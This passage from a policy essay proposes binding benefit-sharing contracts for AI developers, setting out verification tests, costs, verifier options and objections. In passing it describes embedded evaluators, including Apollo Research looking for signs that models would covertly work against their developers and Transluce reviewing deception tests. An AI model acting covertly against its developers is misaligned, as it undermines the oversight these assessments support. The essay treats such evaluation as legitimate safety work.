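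The panel for the safety exception would have three security experts. The developer would choose one, the ministries would choose another, and those two experts would agree on the third. The panel would see the developer's test results in confidence. If Americans can already buy the model, the panel should ask what extra danger would come from letting a midwife in Malawi use it. A gang might collect hundreds of stolen accounts, for example, but the developer could often deal with that by tightening its login checks.

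For the quarterly test, the verifier phones the owners of the 200 accounts and asks each to put a few set questions to the model. It then compares the results with those from anonymous American subscriptions. The contract should tolerate some failures, because phones break and people forget passwords. For example, it could allow a failure rate of 5%, which means an expected 10 failures in 200 accounts, and count the quarter as failed if there are more than 15.

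A developer with a true failure rate of 5% would fail about 4% of these tests by chance, while one with a rate of 10% would fail about 86% of them. But testing three countries every quarter means 12 tests a year, so the first developer would have a 42% chance of failing at least one. Requiring two failures in a row reduces the chance of bad luck to about one in 500 for any pair of tests.

The year's 2,400 calls would cost about $40,000 at the price researchers paid for household interviews in Kenya, and visiting a tenth of the users in person would add about $45,000. If 15% of Malawi's accounts didn't work, the developer would owe only $45,000 a quarter. That might pay for replacements, but it would be a trivial sum for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The extension matters more, because it prevents the developer from saving money by providing poor service until the contract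 runs out.

### Who could check

Four kinds of verifier could do some of this work.

| Verifier | What it could check best | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firm | Shares, payments and usage logs | Rules on independence, and long experience with confidential records | The company usually chooses and pays it |
| Ranking body | Price, speed and quality | It can test products without permission and compare companies | It can't demand records |
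| Public agency | Whatever the law lets it demand | It can compel evidence and impose penalties | It answers to its own government, which may not be the one whose people the promise covers |
| Staff inside the company | Internal records and decisions | They can find problems that nobody has written up for outsiders | The company controls their access |

Ranking bodies have to take companies' word for much of what happens internally. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) records OpenAI's own list of the outside groups that tested its o3 model. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, researchers gave the company a score of zero on disclosure of how it acquired its training data, after it described its sources only in broad terms. The researchers had no power to make OpenAI give a fuller answer.

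Placing outside staff in the company is the newest option. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Six METR employees have company equipment, desks and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, though it can require redactions.

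OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research is looking for signs that models would work covertly against their developers, and the nonprofit laboratory Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR is examining OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is reporting mainly to OpenAI's researchers. All of this work concerns safety, and none of the assessors is checking whether OpenAI or Anthropic shares the benefits of its AI.

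The terms are still a useful model. The table draws on the evaluators' own accounts in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It also draws on Apollo's terms as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

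| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Publication | Its risk assessments | Two reports | One report, covering released models only |
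| What the company can redact | Non-public information | Confidential information, though not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Can the evaluator explain how redactions affected its work? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for its staff and for any additional access, but it will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI declined. Transluce can take disputes to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, which will also receive Transluce's unredacted report. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* adds rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

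OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce describes its access as "not comparable". Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors, since nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but concluded that the terms didn't meet Altman's commitment. An agreed definition of employee-level access would have made it easy to settle whether the pilot met that commitment.

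In its first report under the Anthropic arrangement, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers know this only because METR had the right to tell them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

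Critics doubt that such a verifier can be independent. Before the METR team moved in, Gyges (2026) noted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR admits some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argued that these staff would fail the independence rules for accountants. Gyges also objected that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, whereas a supervisor placed in a bank has legal authority. METR takes no payment for its assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR's openness about the redactions also suggests that it isn't simply protecting Anthropic. The objection about authority is harder to answer, so a benefit-sharing contract should treat any withdrawal of the verifier's access as a failed test.

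Neither draft requires staff to work full time at the developer's offices. For the share pledge, an accounting firm chosen by the custodian could check almost everything from bank records and share registers. For the access pledge, a ranking body or local university could run the calls and buy the American subscriptions, while an accounting firm checked the logs. A public agency with security expertise could advise the panel on the safety exception, as could embedded evaluators, who may already have tested the model. But Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, and those are the models a developer would most often want to hold back. The contract must therefore let the panel announce its decision even if the evaluators have signed agreements that limit what they can publish.

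### Objections to binding terms

A developer that must sign a binding commitment may prefer to promise nothing. Both drafts limit the developer's risk. The access contract covers a fixed number of accounts for five years, and the share payout falls if the share price falls. Fixed terms may also suit investors. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that announcing the fund before the listing helped investors "know what they're buying", and investors would learn more from a set payout than from a discretionary one. But a developer that already gets good publicity from a vague pledge has little reason to exchange it for a strict one, and better drafting won't change that. If the developer withdraws its pledge rather than sign, poorer countries lose only what the pledge would have delivered.

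Developers can also meet a target without helping anyone. The ban on tied grants stops the fund from paying clinics to buy Claude, and the secret test questions make it harder to train a model for the test. Random calls would expose a ministry that had filled its list with officials' relatives. But a fund that has to spend $4.23 billion by December may give it to whichever charities can spend it fastest, and 60,000 accounts could work without improving patients' health. The contract could require a controlled study of patients' health every two years, but holding the developer liable for the results would be unfair, because they also depend on staff, drugs and electricity that it doesn't control.

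AI changes quickly enough that fixed terms can become outdated during a five-year contract. The clauses on the model and price adjust automatically because they follow the American plan and local incomes. The share pledge adjusts for stock splits, so a ten-for-one split would change the baseline from $83 to $8.30 instead of putting the next milestone out of reach. But these adjustments wouldn't help if the developer stopped selling subscriptions, or if another company bought Anthropic and left it without a share price. Each contract therefore needs an arbitrator who can replace an obsolete measure with the closest equivalent, without reducing the value of what the developer owes. People will still disagree about which equivalent is closest, so an arbitrator only reduces the problem.

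Developers worry that audits will expose their secrets. A British parliamentary committee met this objection when it asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. Anthropic refused in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), because the missing material could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair replied the same day under the same title (Byrne, 2026). Byrne argued that Anthropic's reasons for not publishing the material did not rule out sharing it confidentially, and asked for the report on those terms by 11 December.

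Byrne's distinction works better for benefits than for research methods. A competitor would learn very little from the number of Malawian midwives who used a chatbot in March, and the verifier can examine logs in confidence and publish only totals. The draft also ties prices to American prices, which avoids a dispute over costs like Danaher's. Secrecy is therefore a weak reason to refuse either draft, except where the safety panel's work is concerned.

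The hardest objection is about who writes the terms. In the access draft, the ministries sign the contract, list the eligible users, choose one of the panel's members and can enforce the terms themselves. But the developer still chooses which governments to approach and may prefer three that ask for little, and countries outside the contract have no say in the terms.

The share pledge gives poorer countries even less influence, because the fund's managers would choose who receives the money. A better draft would let a separate committee decide how to spend the poorer countries' half. The Global Fund offers a precedent, since its board divides its votes equally between a donor group and a group representing recipient countries, communities and charities. The committee could choose clinics over laptops, or Malawi over Brazil. It couldn't raise the payout above 5%, and Anthropic would have to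 agree to create the committee.
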